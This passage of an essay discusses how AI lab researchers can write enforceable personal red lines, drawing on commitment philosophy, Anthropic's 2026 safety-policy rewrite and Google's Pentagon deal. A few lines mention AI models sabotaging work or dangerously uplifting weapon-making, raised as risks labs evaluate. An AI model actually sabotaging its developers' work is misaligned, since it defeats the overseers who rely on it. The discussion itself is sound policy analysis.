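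Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, makes this objection in the book *The Infinity Machine* when describing his attempts to negotiate safeguards with Google. He says "it's not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance", because the lines will probably be in the wrong places. He thinks that people have to adapt because nobody knows what the technology will do, and that someone who has earned the company's trust can help decide each safety question as it arises.

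Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in 2026 over a military contract, answered that a person with a say in the company's decisions comes under the same pressure as a formal safeguard and has worse incentives: shares, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the company. Turner also criticised another remark by Hassabis, that the company's principles had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Turner argued that this is not a principle, because a rule of deciding each case as it arises can't be broken. In Turner's view, people commit to a principle in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, even when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms.

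Turner is right that a promise to weigh things up rules nothing out. It could still guide an honest judge, but nobody else could use it to tell honest weighing from rationalisation. His reply doesn't fully answer Hassabis's objection, though, because if a line is in the wrong place, being unable to talk oneself out of it makes things worse. They disagree about which mistake is more common, rationalising or drawing the line in the wrong place, and each offers only his own experience of one company as evidence. Hassabis was also talking about rules for an organisation, where a badly drawn charter can misdirect thousands of people for years. The harm from a badly drawn personal line is usually limited to one person losing a job.

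Holton accepts that people must sometimes reconsider a resolution, and compares this to driving a car with a fuel warning light. Drivers don't have to keep checking the gauge, because the light comes on when the tank is nearly empty. Similarly, people may leave a resolution alone until something serious enough prompts them to reconsider it. Reconsidering a diet too readily hardly matters, because an occasional indulgence does no harm. Holton admits having no easy answer for cases where a mistake would matter a great deal.

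### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Suppose the day comes and Dana does reconsider, and sincerely concludes that staying would be better. Leaving anyway because of a decision made two years earlier looks irrational. Bales and Handfield (2021) describe the general problem that an act can seem rational given a person's present beliefs and desires but irrational given their resolution. Temptation often shifts both beliefs and desires, so this conflict arises in the very cases resolutions are meant for.

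The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, devised an extreme version. An eccentric billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. The puzzle then goes like this:

1. At midnight a reliable brain scanner will check whether you intend to drink the toxin the following afternoon. If it detects that intention, the billionaire will pay you a million dollars in the morning.
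2. You don't have to drink it. The money will be in your account, or not, hours before the time for drinking.
3. You therefore plan to form the intention, collect the money and change your mind. But a person who plans to change their mind does not intend to drink, and the scanner will detect that.
4. So you must really mean to drink it. That seems fine, since a million dollars is well worth a day's illness.
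5. By the afternoon, however, drinking can no longer affect the money. You will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to do so.
6. You know this at midnight, so you can't form the intention, even though you have a million reasons to.

The contract forbids hiring a hitman to kill you if you fail to drink, promising someone else that you will drink, or getting a hypnotist to implant the intention. This rules out precommitments and promises to others, leaving only a resolution to drink. Kavka concluded that intentions are only partly voluntary, because our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as our evidence limits what we can believe.

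A red line meant purely as a deterrent has the same structure. Dana benefits if the lab believes Dana will leave. Once the lab has released the model, leaving can no longer deter that release, and Dana would lose half the shares by going. If Dana foresees this, Dana will find it hard to sincerely intend to leave, and the threat will be a bluff. The puzzle disappears if Dana also believes that staying would be complicity in the release, because that is a reason to leave even after the release has happened. Someone who draws a line mainly to influence their employer should therefore check whether they would still want to leave if the influence failed.

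The philosopher David Gauthier, in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), argued that it can be rational to carry out such an intention. Suppose you and I are neighbours who need each other's help with the harvest. You will help me first if I can sincerely assure you that I will help you afterwards. But if I always do whatever is best for me from that moment on, I won't help you once my crops are in. Knowing this, I can't give you the assurance, and I harvest alone. Gauthier concluded that we should judge a way of making decisions by its whole effect on our lives, including the opportunities it opens. By that standard you should drink the toxin, because a person who can form the intention and carry it out ends up ill for a day and a million dollars richer.

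Gauthier's limit is that keeping the commitment must leave you better off than if you had never made it. An assurance that has already gained you something, such as a harvest, can pass this test, but a threat that has failed usually can't. If the lab releases the model despite Dana's warning, and Dana leaves only to carry out the threat, Dana is worse off than if there had been no threat.

He also considered bad commitments. If you promise to meet someone, forgetting that you need the time to prepare for an important interview, you may break the promise, provided that the other person is barely inconvenienced. But if you offer $100 for something the seller would have sold for $50, you should still pay the $100. Similarly, a red line can be foolish or merely stricter than necessary. Only a foolish line is clearly worth abandoning, but a strict one will probably also feel foolish when the researcher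 has to apply it.

Parfit (2001) thought Gauthier's view led to absurd results. In his example, you have made yourself into someone who ignores threats, and this once saved your life. Now somebody threatens to blow you up unless you hand over a coconut. Gauthier's view implies that you should keep the coconut and die, because your disposition has done you more good than harm overall. Levy also rejects Gauthier's argument in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, and rejects the suggestion that intending to drink the toxin amounts to a promise to oneself that one then has reason to keep.

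Michael Bratman's *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009) starts from how plans organise our lives over time and with other people, and uses regret to test whether to stick to a resolution. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a resolution passes if you would be glad at the end of the plan that you stuck to it, and would regret abandoning it. The notes contrast this test with two simpler policies. One is to resolve only on what you expect to prefer at the time, which means giving in to temptation. The other is to rank your options as you did when you made the resolution, which makes you resemble a machine locked into its plan.

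Bratman's test separates the toxin from ordinary temptation. Someone who refuses a cigarette is usually glad afterwards, whereas someone who drinks the toxin after the money has arrived has only made themselves ill. They should therefore not drink, and Kavka's problem about forming the intention remains. For Dana, the test gives a sensible result if the released model really was dangerous, but it works less well when change is gradual. After ten comfortable years Dana may not regret having stayed, because whatever weakened Dana's judgement will have weakened the regret too. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, bases the stability of intentions on a person's trust in their own earlier judgement, and relies on a narrower regret, that of having misplaced that trust.

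Holton offers another solution. Suppose a young, healthy smoker ought to give up soon. If she has resolved to stop today, she should refuse this morning's cigarette, but if she has resolved to stop next week, she may as well smoke it. She seems to have created a reason just by deciding, which philosophers call bootstrapping. Holton answers that refusing to reconsider a resolution is different from reconsidering it and keeping it. Even if she might reasonably change her mind on reopening the question, it can be reasonable not to reopen it, because people who keep such questions closed do better in the long run.

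The value of deciding in advance depends on being able to avoid reconsidering the decision. Holton thinks a resolution combines an intention to do something with a second intention not to let the first be deflected. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can corrupt the second intention as easily as the first. If so, a person with a lot to lose would be unwise to rely on a resolution alone, and has a reason to add a promise or a precommitment.

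### Dana's choice in numbers

Suppose Dana's unvested shares are worth $400,000 today. The share price is rising and the lab keeps adding new grants, so the total grows by $40,000 a quarter even as older shares vest. Each quarter, the lab's conduct also gets slightly worse, as it shortens a test, softens a summary or skips a review. Today, Dana would give up $100,000 per step to avoid being part of a lab that had taken these steps.

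The table compares the value of the shares with the sacrifice Dana would accept. The last column assumes that Dana gets used to the lab's conduct, so each step seems half as bad as it would have at the start.

| Quarter | Unvested shares | Sacrifice Dana would accept, judged today | Sacrifice after getting used to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $440,000 | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $560,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
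| 7 | $680,000 | $700,000 | $350,000 |
| 12 | $880,000 | $1,200,000 | $600,000 |
| 41 | $2,040,000 | $4,100,000 | $2,050,000 |

By today's standards Dana should leave in quarter 7, and a line fixed now at the seventh step would lead Dana to leave then. If Dana makes a new decision each time and gets used to the lab's conduct, Dana stays until quarter 41, more than ten years from now. If the shares grew by $50,000 a quarter, Dana would never leave. The fixed line takes the money into account, since today's judgement already counts the shares in full, and only stops Dana's standards from drifting.

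The fixed line does worse if its trigger often gives false alarms. Dana's actual line is to leave if the lab releases a model that failed its test. Suppose that leaving is $680,000 better than staying if the model is dangerous, and $680,000 worse if the test was faulty. If 70 out of 100 such releases involve a dangerous model, Dana leaves all 100 times and is right 70 times and wrong 30 times, for a net score of 40.

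Suppose Dana instead decides each case as it arises and always recognises a faulty test, but rationalises staying in 80 percent of the dangerous cases. Dana leaves correctly 14 times and never by mistake, for a score of 14, so the fixed line is much better. If Dana rationalises staying in only 20 percent of the dangerous cases, the score rises to 56 and the fixed line is worse. When the two mistakes are equally bad, as in this example, a fixed line is better only if it prevents more rationalised stays than it causes needless departures. Someone who never rationalised would benefit from a fixed line only as a deterrent.

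A fixed line also fails if the harm comes from something it doesn't cover. The lab might stop testing its models, so that none of them ever fails a test. If Dana has come to see everything short of the line as acceptable, the line will have made it easier to stay at the lab.

### Experiments on keeping commitments

A personal red line has the same form as what psychologists call an implementation intention, a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y." *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests of whether such plans help people achieve their goals and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. An effect of that size would put a typical person with a plan ahead of about 74 percent of people without one. A later meta-analysis, *The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), covered 642 tests and found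 effects from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome.

Holton cites an experiment in which dieters did better with a plan such as "If there are left-overs, I will freeze them immediately." When they added "because I want to remain slim", the benefit disappeared. Holton thinks the added reason prompted them to reconsider the plan and find a reason to eat. If that holds for red lines, people should keep the trigger separate from the argument for it. But one diet study is weak support for that advice, and someone who forgets why they drew a line can't tell when it no longer serves its purpose.

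Economists have tested precommitments with money. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered randomly chosen smokers in the Philippines a savings account for six months. Those who then passed a urine test for nicotine got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11 percent of the smokers accepted. Smokers who received the offer, including those who declined it, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who received no offer. If the offer helped only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by very roughly 30 points, so the contract seems to have worked well for the few people who wanted it. The difference between the two groups was still there in surprise tests at twelve months.

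The evidence on promises of honesty is more mixed. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people filled in forms more truthfully if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. Kristal and colleagues (2020), who included the original researchers, failed to reproduce this in *Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021 because its data appeared to be fabricated.

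Zickfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they could keep more money by under-reporting their income. Ten oaths raised honest reporting by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven made no statistically significant difference. Experts failed to predict which oaths would work best, so a researcher who writes a pledge has little reason to trust their own sense of whether its wording will help them keep it.

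None of these experiments involved anything like giving up a career. If-then plans probably work partly by reminding people when to act, and Dana is unlikely to need a reminder to resign. The players in the tax game took their oath just before they had a chance to cheat, for small sums, whereas Dana may have to keep to a line for years and then give up hundreds of thousands of dollars. The smoking study is closer, because it lasted for months and put people's own savings at risk. But smokers can practise refusing every day, and a urine test settles whether they succeeded. Dana would have to act once, without practice, perhaps while colleagues argued that the test showing the line had been crossed was faulty. A similar contract would outweigh $680,000 in shares only if Dana put up a comparable sum, and most of the smokers turned down the contract even though they could choose how much to risk.

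## How to write a red line that can be applied

Dana's line is "If we release a model that failed our own safety test, I leave." It has a trigger and a response, but Dana hasn't decided what would count as proof, how soon to leave, whom to tell or when the line may change. Dana, or a manager who wanted Dana to stay, could argue about any of these.

### The parts of a usable line

A good trigger is something that happens on a particular day, such as a release, a signature or a vote. If the trigger is that their employer has "become reckless", people can put off for years deciding whether it has happened. The trigger must also be serious enough to justify the response. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days after the deadline in its own policy. Anyone who had vowed to resign over any breach of that policy would have had to resign over a three-day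 delay or start making exceptions.

People should also decide what evidence would convince them that the trigger has occurred. They might insist on seeing a test result themselves, or on hearing it from two people who have seen it. Such a standard stops them from resigning over a rumour or demanding more and more proof because they dislike the answer.

A red line needs to describe the planned response in enough detail that a milder one clearly wouldn't satisfy it. Someone who has written "I will act" can send a worried message to a manager and feel that they have kept their word. "I will hand in my notice and tell my team why" is much harder to replace with something milder.

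Without a deadline, a person can sincerely intend to leave and still be there years later. A deadline of a few weeks is better than a very short one because it gives the employer a chance to reverse the decision and the employee time to see a lawyer.

A researcher should give a copy of the red line to a friend who can ask about it, because people forget what they wrote or remember a less strict version.

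Lastly, the line needs a rule for changing it, which should let people correct a mistake but not loosen the line merely because it has become hard to keep. A two-month waiting period would mostly achieve this, because someone who wanted to loosen the line in the week of a release couldn't do so until two months later.

### An Anthropic employee's list

An Anthropic employee has published some personal red lines on a forum. The author goes by Zac and is almost certainly Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who also announced the company's safety policy there in 2023. Hatfield-Dodds wrote the commitments down before joining, or later when a new subject such as the safety policy came up. Some are hard lines and others are soft. Hatfield-Dodds wasn't comfortable giving the full list or the exact wording, but named four things that would lead to quitting:

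1. Hatfield-Dodds comes to think that Anthropic is bad for the world on balance.
2. The company loses its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint most of the directors, and gets no good replacement.
3. Anthropic severely or wilfully violates its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is its company safety policy, or misleads the public about it.
4. Hatfield-Dodds loses trust in the integrity of the company's leaders.

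Some of the soft lines also limit which reasons can count in the judgement. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, will not count pay or pledged donations as a reason to avoid leaving or speaking out. A rule like this is useful in any soft line because it excludes the most tempting argument in advance.

The line about the trust looks like the clearest of the four, since anyone can find out whether the trust still exists, but its existence doesn't guarantee oversight. A commenter argued that the trust already provided little real oversight, and that Anthropic's leaders had a lot of influence over whom it appointed. Hatfield-Dodds answered that influence is very different from control. Taking away the trust's power to appoint a majority of the board would require its consent or some extremely difficult legal amendments, and the company also sent it safety reports before each release. Both could be right,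 because a body can keep all its legal powers and seldom use them. The protection that Hatfield-Dodds cared about would then be gone without the event named in the line ever happening.

### Anthropic's new policy of February 2026

The line about the safety policy met a harder test in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy.

In the original version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, meaning to stop making them more capable, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It added that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. Anthropic called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies.

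Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, still contained the promise. If a model in training became too capable for the company's existing security, Anthropic would "pause training" until it had better security. Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

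The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but it wrote of the stronger measures it recommends for more dangerous models that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay a highly capable model in some circumstances. For example, it promises to do so if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.

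Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. It admitted that this situation had not arisen yet. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had acted slowly and that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. It also doubted that one company could provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the more flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", an allusion to Ulysses.

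Outside opinion was divided. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, said they disliked the change at first but then changed their minds. They thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused, and that it was better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. They still expected the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also preferred breaking the commitments openly to breaking them silently later, but reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word.

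### If that was not a violation, what would be?

A commenter asked Hatfield-Dodds what would count as a violation if Anthropic could rewrite the policy once it became too burdensome. The only case the commenter could see was the company being bad for the world overall, and the list already had a separate line for that.

Hatfield-Dodds replied that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions", and gave examples of serious violations under the new version:

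1. Anthropic goes ahead with a model on the grounds that competitors' models are just as risky, without the approval of both the board and the trust.
2. It breaks its promise to delay when it is in the lead.
3. It knowingly puts misleading content in a risk report, one of the regular public assessments that the new policy requires.
4. It removes too much from the risk reports that it gives to external reviewers.
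5. It retaliates against an employee who reports a breach of the policy.

Hatfield-Dodds also thought the new policy was a better response to the situation than the old one. Governments had done less than Hatfield-Dodds had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. The objection to the old policy was not its cost but that following it would not have led to good outcomes. A bad rewrite might well have crossed the lines about the company's effect on the world or its leaders' integrity, but this one did not.

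This is a reasonable answer. Anthropic had said from the start that it would revise the policy, and a researcher who thinks the revision makes the world safer has no reason to resign over it. But the answer also shows that a red line about violating a policy protects against little if the employer writes the policy, because the line applies only when the company breaks a rule without changing it first. The five examples have the same weakness, and one of them soon became harder for most staff to check. In February Anthropic promised to show complete risk reports to all staff with regular security clearance. In July, according to Anthropic, it reduced this to at least 200 employees. Anyone outside that group can't compare the public report with the full one, so it would be hard for them to tell if the public one was misleading.

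Another commenter focused on the words "misleading the public about it", and guessed that most people had understood the promise to pause as "we won't do this", without "unless we publicly change our mind first". Anthropic, the commenter said, could easily have corrected them. Williams and Freund likewise found that many people seemed to think the promise was binding, and that the company failed to correct that impression. In *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, the 2023 forum post announcing the policy, Hatfield-Dodds had told readers that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. However, the published policy included both the exception and the procedure for changing the policy.

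Whether Anthropic crossed this line depends on whether leaving a convenient misunderstanding uncorrected counts as misleading people, and on whether the misleading has to be wilful. A commenter had already asked Hatfield-Dodds whether "severe or willful" applied to both halves of the sentence. Such questions are worth settling as soon as someone raises them, because after the event any answer that lets the author stay will look self-serving, even if it is honest.

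### Why lines fail

If a red line's trigger refers to a document the employer controls, the employer can change the trigger. Anthropic has changed several of its own thresholds, including one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 it announced that its latest model had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later its new policy dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic may have had good reasons, and it did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the latest model. But an employee who had resolved to act "when we reach the automation threshold" would now have been waiting for a more capable model. A researcher can avoid this by writing the substance of the threshold into the red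 line, for example "if a model can do an entry-level researcher's job and we have not explained in writing how we control it, whatever our policy says by then."

Some triggers are events that nobody can observe. A researcher might resolve, for example, to leave if the company releases a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results of such studies were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were already available by the time they arrived. A line about this danger has to specify what happens in case of doubt. Anthropic's 2025 policy did so by requiring the company to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise.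 A researcher can do the same by resolving to leave if the company releases a model without publishing evidence that it is safe in this respect.

A company can also cross a line so gradually that no single step seems to call for action. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter safeguards, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security had to stop. The company called this a minor revision, and perhaps it was. But someone who compares each revision only with the previous one may accept 20 of them without noticing how far the policy has moved. It helps to keep a dated copy of the policy that was in force when one joined, and to compare each new version with it.

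Other lines are so extreme that nobody will reach them, or will reach them only when it is too late for refusing to matter. "I will quit if our model tries to kill people" has a clear trigger that almost everyone would accept, but resigning on that day would achieve very little. Researchers can check for this by asking whether anything that could plausibly happen in the next two years would cross the line. They should also ask whether the line covers what worries them. Jacob Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He resigned because he feared that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners in future, so a line about misconduct would not have led him to leave.

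### Other ways to commit

A red line can cover a person's own work instead of the company's conduct. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, proposed a pledge that would have ruled out work on improving RLHF, on making assistants "helpful, honest and harmless", and on the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. Gao thinks the average safety job at a lab is probably harmful but some safety work does good, and wanted the pledge to steer people towards that work.

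Researchers can apply a rule like Gao's without access to any secret results, because they know what they are working on. But a manager can present almost any project as useful for safety. In another discussion of lab jobs, a commenter warned that employers replace the question "how much will this help safety?" with "am I sure this will never help?", and asked how often a junior engineer could say no before being fired. A list of forbidden projects is less vulnerable to this pressure than a ban on "capabilities work", because people can argue about whether each assignment counts as capabilities work. One critic of Gao's pledge would rather have people ask, before each project, whether it is close to the most useful thing they could do. That would rule out pointless safety work that Gao's rule allows, but researchers would again have to decide while a manager waits for an answer.

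William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI after working on alignment there for three years, wrote eight principles for people in a race to build AI that can do most things humans can. They include having a strategy for getting out of the race, seriously attempting alternatives to it, and noticing when you can't uphold your own principles. Saunders began thinking about them when OpenAI drafted a safety policy without specifying whether it would release a model in the policy's most dangerous category. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff really couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit to not releasing such a model unless it could reduce the risk, and the company made such a commitment.

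Principles, unlike triggers, cover situations that nobody foresaw, but they are harder to apply. Saunders wrote that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and suggested that the benefits might have to be ten times the harms. After a critic objected that this would cripple responsible developers, he dropped the number and proposed something like a 95 percent chance of doing more good than harm, allowing for one's own bias. People at a lab can disagree indefinitely about whether their work meets that standard. Saunders also suggested a more unusual kind of line, which is to decide how likely a campaign for a pause would have to be to succeed before you would quit and support it. Its advantage is that it applies to an opportunity, while most lines apply only to wrongdoing.

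The Anthropic researcher objected that public red lines would become a checkbox exercise, so Lovkush proposed that people state every six months that they had reflected on red lines. People could copy and paste these statements too, but Lovkush thought most would not claim to have reflected unless they had, whereas someone might honestly publish a red line and later change their mind. The proposal then became a private conversation every six months. The researcher disliked this at first because it sounded like an inquisition, but by Lovkush's account could find no good reason against it. They parted without exchanging contact details. Setting a date with a named person would have made the conversation more likely to happen.

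Yellow lines, which commit a researcher only to a serious review, are useful for gradual changes and for suspicions the researcher can't confirm. A researcher might commit to a review after any weakening of the safety policy, or after the third colleague resigns over safety. The danger is that every review ends with a decision to stay. To prevent this, the researcher can write down beforehand what would have to be true for staying to be right, and ask somebody outside the company to read the answer.

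Some people try to remove the financial pressure. One Anthropic employee fairly seriously considered irrevocably committing all their shares to charity, or never taking possession of them, mainly to show colleagues they had no financial stake. Another made a legally binding pledge to give half of theirs to charity, and said that Anthropic matches such gifts, at three to one for relatively early employees, on up to half of their shares.

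A pledge like this can increase the pressure to stay. Suppose Dana's lab offers the same terms and Dana pledges half of the $400,000 in unvested shares. If the shares vest, Dana keeps $200,000, and charities get $200,000 from Dana and $600,000 from the lab. Leaving early would now cost Dana and the charities a total of $1 million. This is presumably why Hatfield-Dodds excluded pledged donations as well as pay. Declining the shares avoids the problem, but one commenter pointed out that an employee who keeps them may be more persuasive when arguing for a costly safety measure, because the employee can say that it will hurt their own shares too.

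In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon explains that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation because he left after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer.

Living below one's salary is less drastic and probably practical for more people. Joe Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he would be comfortable if he quit or if the shares lost their value. A researcher who does this may still want more money, but won't have to worry about paying the mortgage on reaching a red line.

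### Private, witnessed and public lines

Keeping a red line private carries no risk for the researcher, who can revise it freely while learning about the job. But a private line can't deter the employer, and nobody else will notice if the researcher ignores it. Writing it down in a dated note is still much better than relying on memory, because the note fixes the wording.

Telling a witness about the line adds some social pressure at little risk, if the witness is discreet and the line contains no confidential information. One reply to Saunders's principles quoted advice against being accountable to too large an audience, which will understand only simple principles, or to people so close to you that they miss your inconsistencies. A colleague knows the facts but has the same friends and the same kind of shares as the researcher. A commenter described a friend who had thought hard about joining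 OpenAI, concluded that the work was good, and a few months after quitting was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. The story is second-hand, but it is a reason to have at least one witness who has never worked at the lab.

A public line can deter the employer, but it also shows managers how far they can go and lets strangers demand explanations. Hatfield-Dodds had to defend the wording of the list to several strangers, and eventually said that more public debate was unlikely to be a good use of time. Publishing only a sample, as Hatfield-Dodds did, is a sensible compromise, because outsiders can hold the author to the published lines while the company can't be sure where the others are. For most researchers a witnessed line is probably the best choice, and going public makes sense mainly for people whose departure would badly hurt the company.

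### Dana's line, rewritten

Suppose that Dana's lab tests each model with 100 requests for help in making a dangerous virus. A model passes if it gives usable help with no more than five. Dana rewrites the line like this:

1. Trigger: people outside the lab can use a model, directly or through another company, for anything except safety testing, and the model either gave usable help with more than five requests in the January version of the test or never took it. A newer version replaces the January one only if the lab adopted it before testing that model.
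2. Evidence: I have seen the score, or two people who saw it have told me. If I have only heard a rumour, I will ask the head of safety for the score in writing. If I still don't have it after 14 days, I will stop working on the model and review whether to stay.
3. Response: I will object in writing. Unless the lab withdraws the model, I will then resign and tell my team why.
4. Deadline: I will object within two days of having the evidence and hand in my notice within 30.
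5. Witnesses: a colleague who runs the tests and a friend in another industry each have a copy.
6. Changes: I can make the line stricter at any time. I can loosen it only 60 days after giving both witnesses my reasons, and never for a model that the lab has already tested.

The 30 days give Dana time to ask a lawyer about the visa. The friend's copy leaves out the details of the test, which are confidential. The table compares the two versions.

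| Event | Old line | New line |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps with eight requests. The lab quietly raises the limit to ten and releases it as a pass. | Unclear, because the model passed the lab's test as it now stands. | Crossed. The lab changed the limit after testing the model, so the limit of five still applies. |
| A cloud company sells access to a model that failed. The lab points out that it has released nothing itself. | Unclear, because "we" did not release the model. | Crossed, because the cloud company's customers can use the model. |
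| Dana hears over lunch that a newly released model failed, but can't see the score. | Unclear. Dana could resign over gossip or ignore it. | Not crossed yet. Dana asks for the score, and after 14 days without an answer stops working on the model and reviews whether to stay. |

The new line is better in all three cases, but its precision could require Dana to resign over a faulty test. In the first case, the lab might have raised the limit because four of the eight requests turned out to be harmless. An exception for honest corrections would prevent this, but any manager who moved a limit could call it an honest correction. Dana could let an outside expert decide whether a correction was honest, if the lab would let the expert see the test.

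The rule about rumours is also a compromise. A lab can avoid triggering Dana's resignation by never showing Dana the score, though it then loses Dana's work on the model. Treating a missing score as a failing one would close this loophole, but Dana might then have to resign because a manager was on holiday and hadn't shared the score.

The new line still covers only models that people outside the lab can use. Williams and Freund point out that a model can be dangerous before its public release, and Anthropic's risk reports now cover some models that only its own staff use. If Dana's lab used a failed model to help design the next one, the lab would not cross either version of the line. Dana could add a yellow line for that, but would first have to find out whether anyone on the testing team would know about it.

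## A public pledge tested by Google's Pentagon contract

Most public pledges are much shorter than Dana's rewritten line. In the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), thousands of people promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. Eight years later, when several signatories were running the lab that builds Google's AI models, Google agreed to let the US military use those models for any lawful purpose.

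### What the signatories promised

Lethal autonomous weapons can find, target and kill a person without a human making or authorising the decision, as the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) explains. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, announced a pledge against these weapons at an AI conference in Stockholm in July 2018. According to the institute (2018), over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by then, including Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* adds DeepMind's other founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Open Forum's *Tech leaders sign global pledge against autonomous weapons* lists Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research. Some of these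 people had already signed letters asking the United Nations to act, but this was their first promise about their own conduct, according to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018).

The pledge defines neither "participate in" nor "support". An engineer who writes targeting software for an autonomous drone plainly participates. "Support" must cover something more, or the second verb would be redundant, but it could mean anything from financing a weapons factory to improving a general-purpose model that an army also buys. The pledge also doesn't specify what signatories should do if their employer supports autonomous weapons. It has no expiry date, but its stated reason is the absence of international laws against these weapons, so it would presumably lapse if governments passed such laws.

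A signatory could have settled most of this in advance with a line such as "If my employer supplies a model to an armed force without a binding ban on using it in autonomous weapons, I will stop working on that model within 60 days." But few people were thinking about such sales in 2018, when language models could barely write a coherent page.

### Google's principles in 2018 and 2025

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. The company said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

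In February 2025 Google removed the exclusions for weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. The revised principles still call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. Google had already won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract in 2022. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a chatbot service running on Gemini, Google's main AI model, and in March 2026 Google supplied Gemini agents for the Pentagon's three million staff to use on unclassified systems.

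Google was free to change its principles, just as a lab can change its safety policy. But Hassabis and Dean were still bound by the pledge, because they had made it personally.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to permit every lawful use of their models. Anthropic took on other military work but refused to drop its contract's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. According to AI Directory, he threatened to cancel the contract, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and possibly invoke a law that can force companies to put the government's needs first.

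The Pentagon denied that the dispute was about surveillance or autonomous weapons. A senior official told CNN that "legality is the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user", according to Platformer. Hegseth reportedly compared Anthropic's limits to telling the military that it couldn't use a particular aircraft for a particular mission. The Pentagon has a good argument, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. The argument is weaker where the law sets no limits, and no US law specifically bans autonomous weapons.

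When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic sued, and a judge called the label "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". In September the case was still in court, and the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

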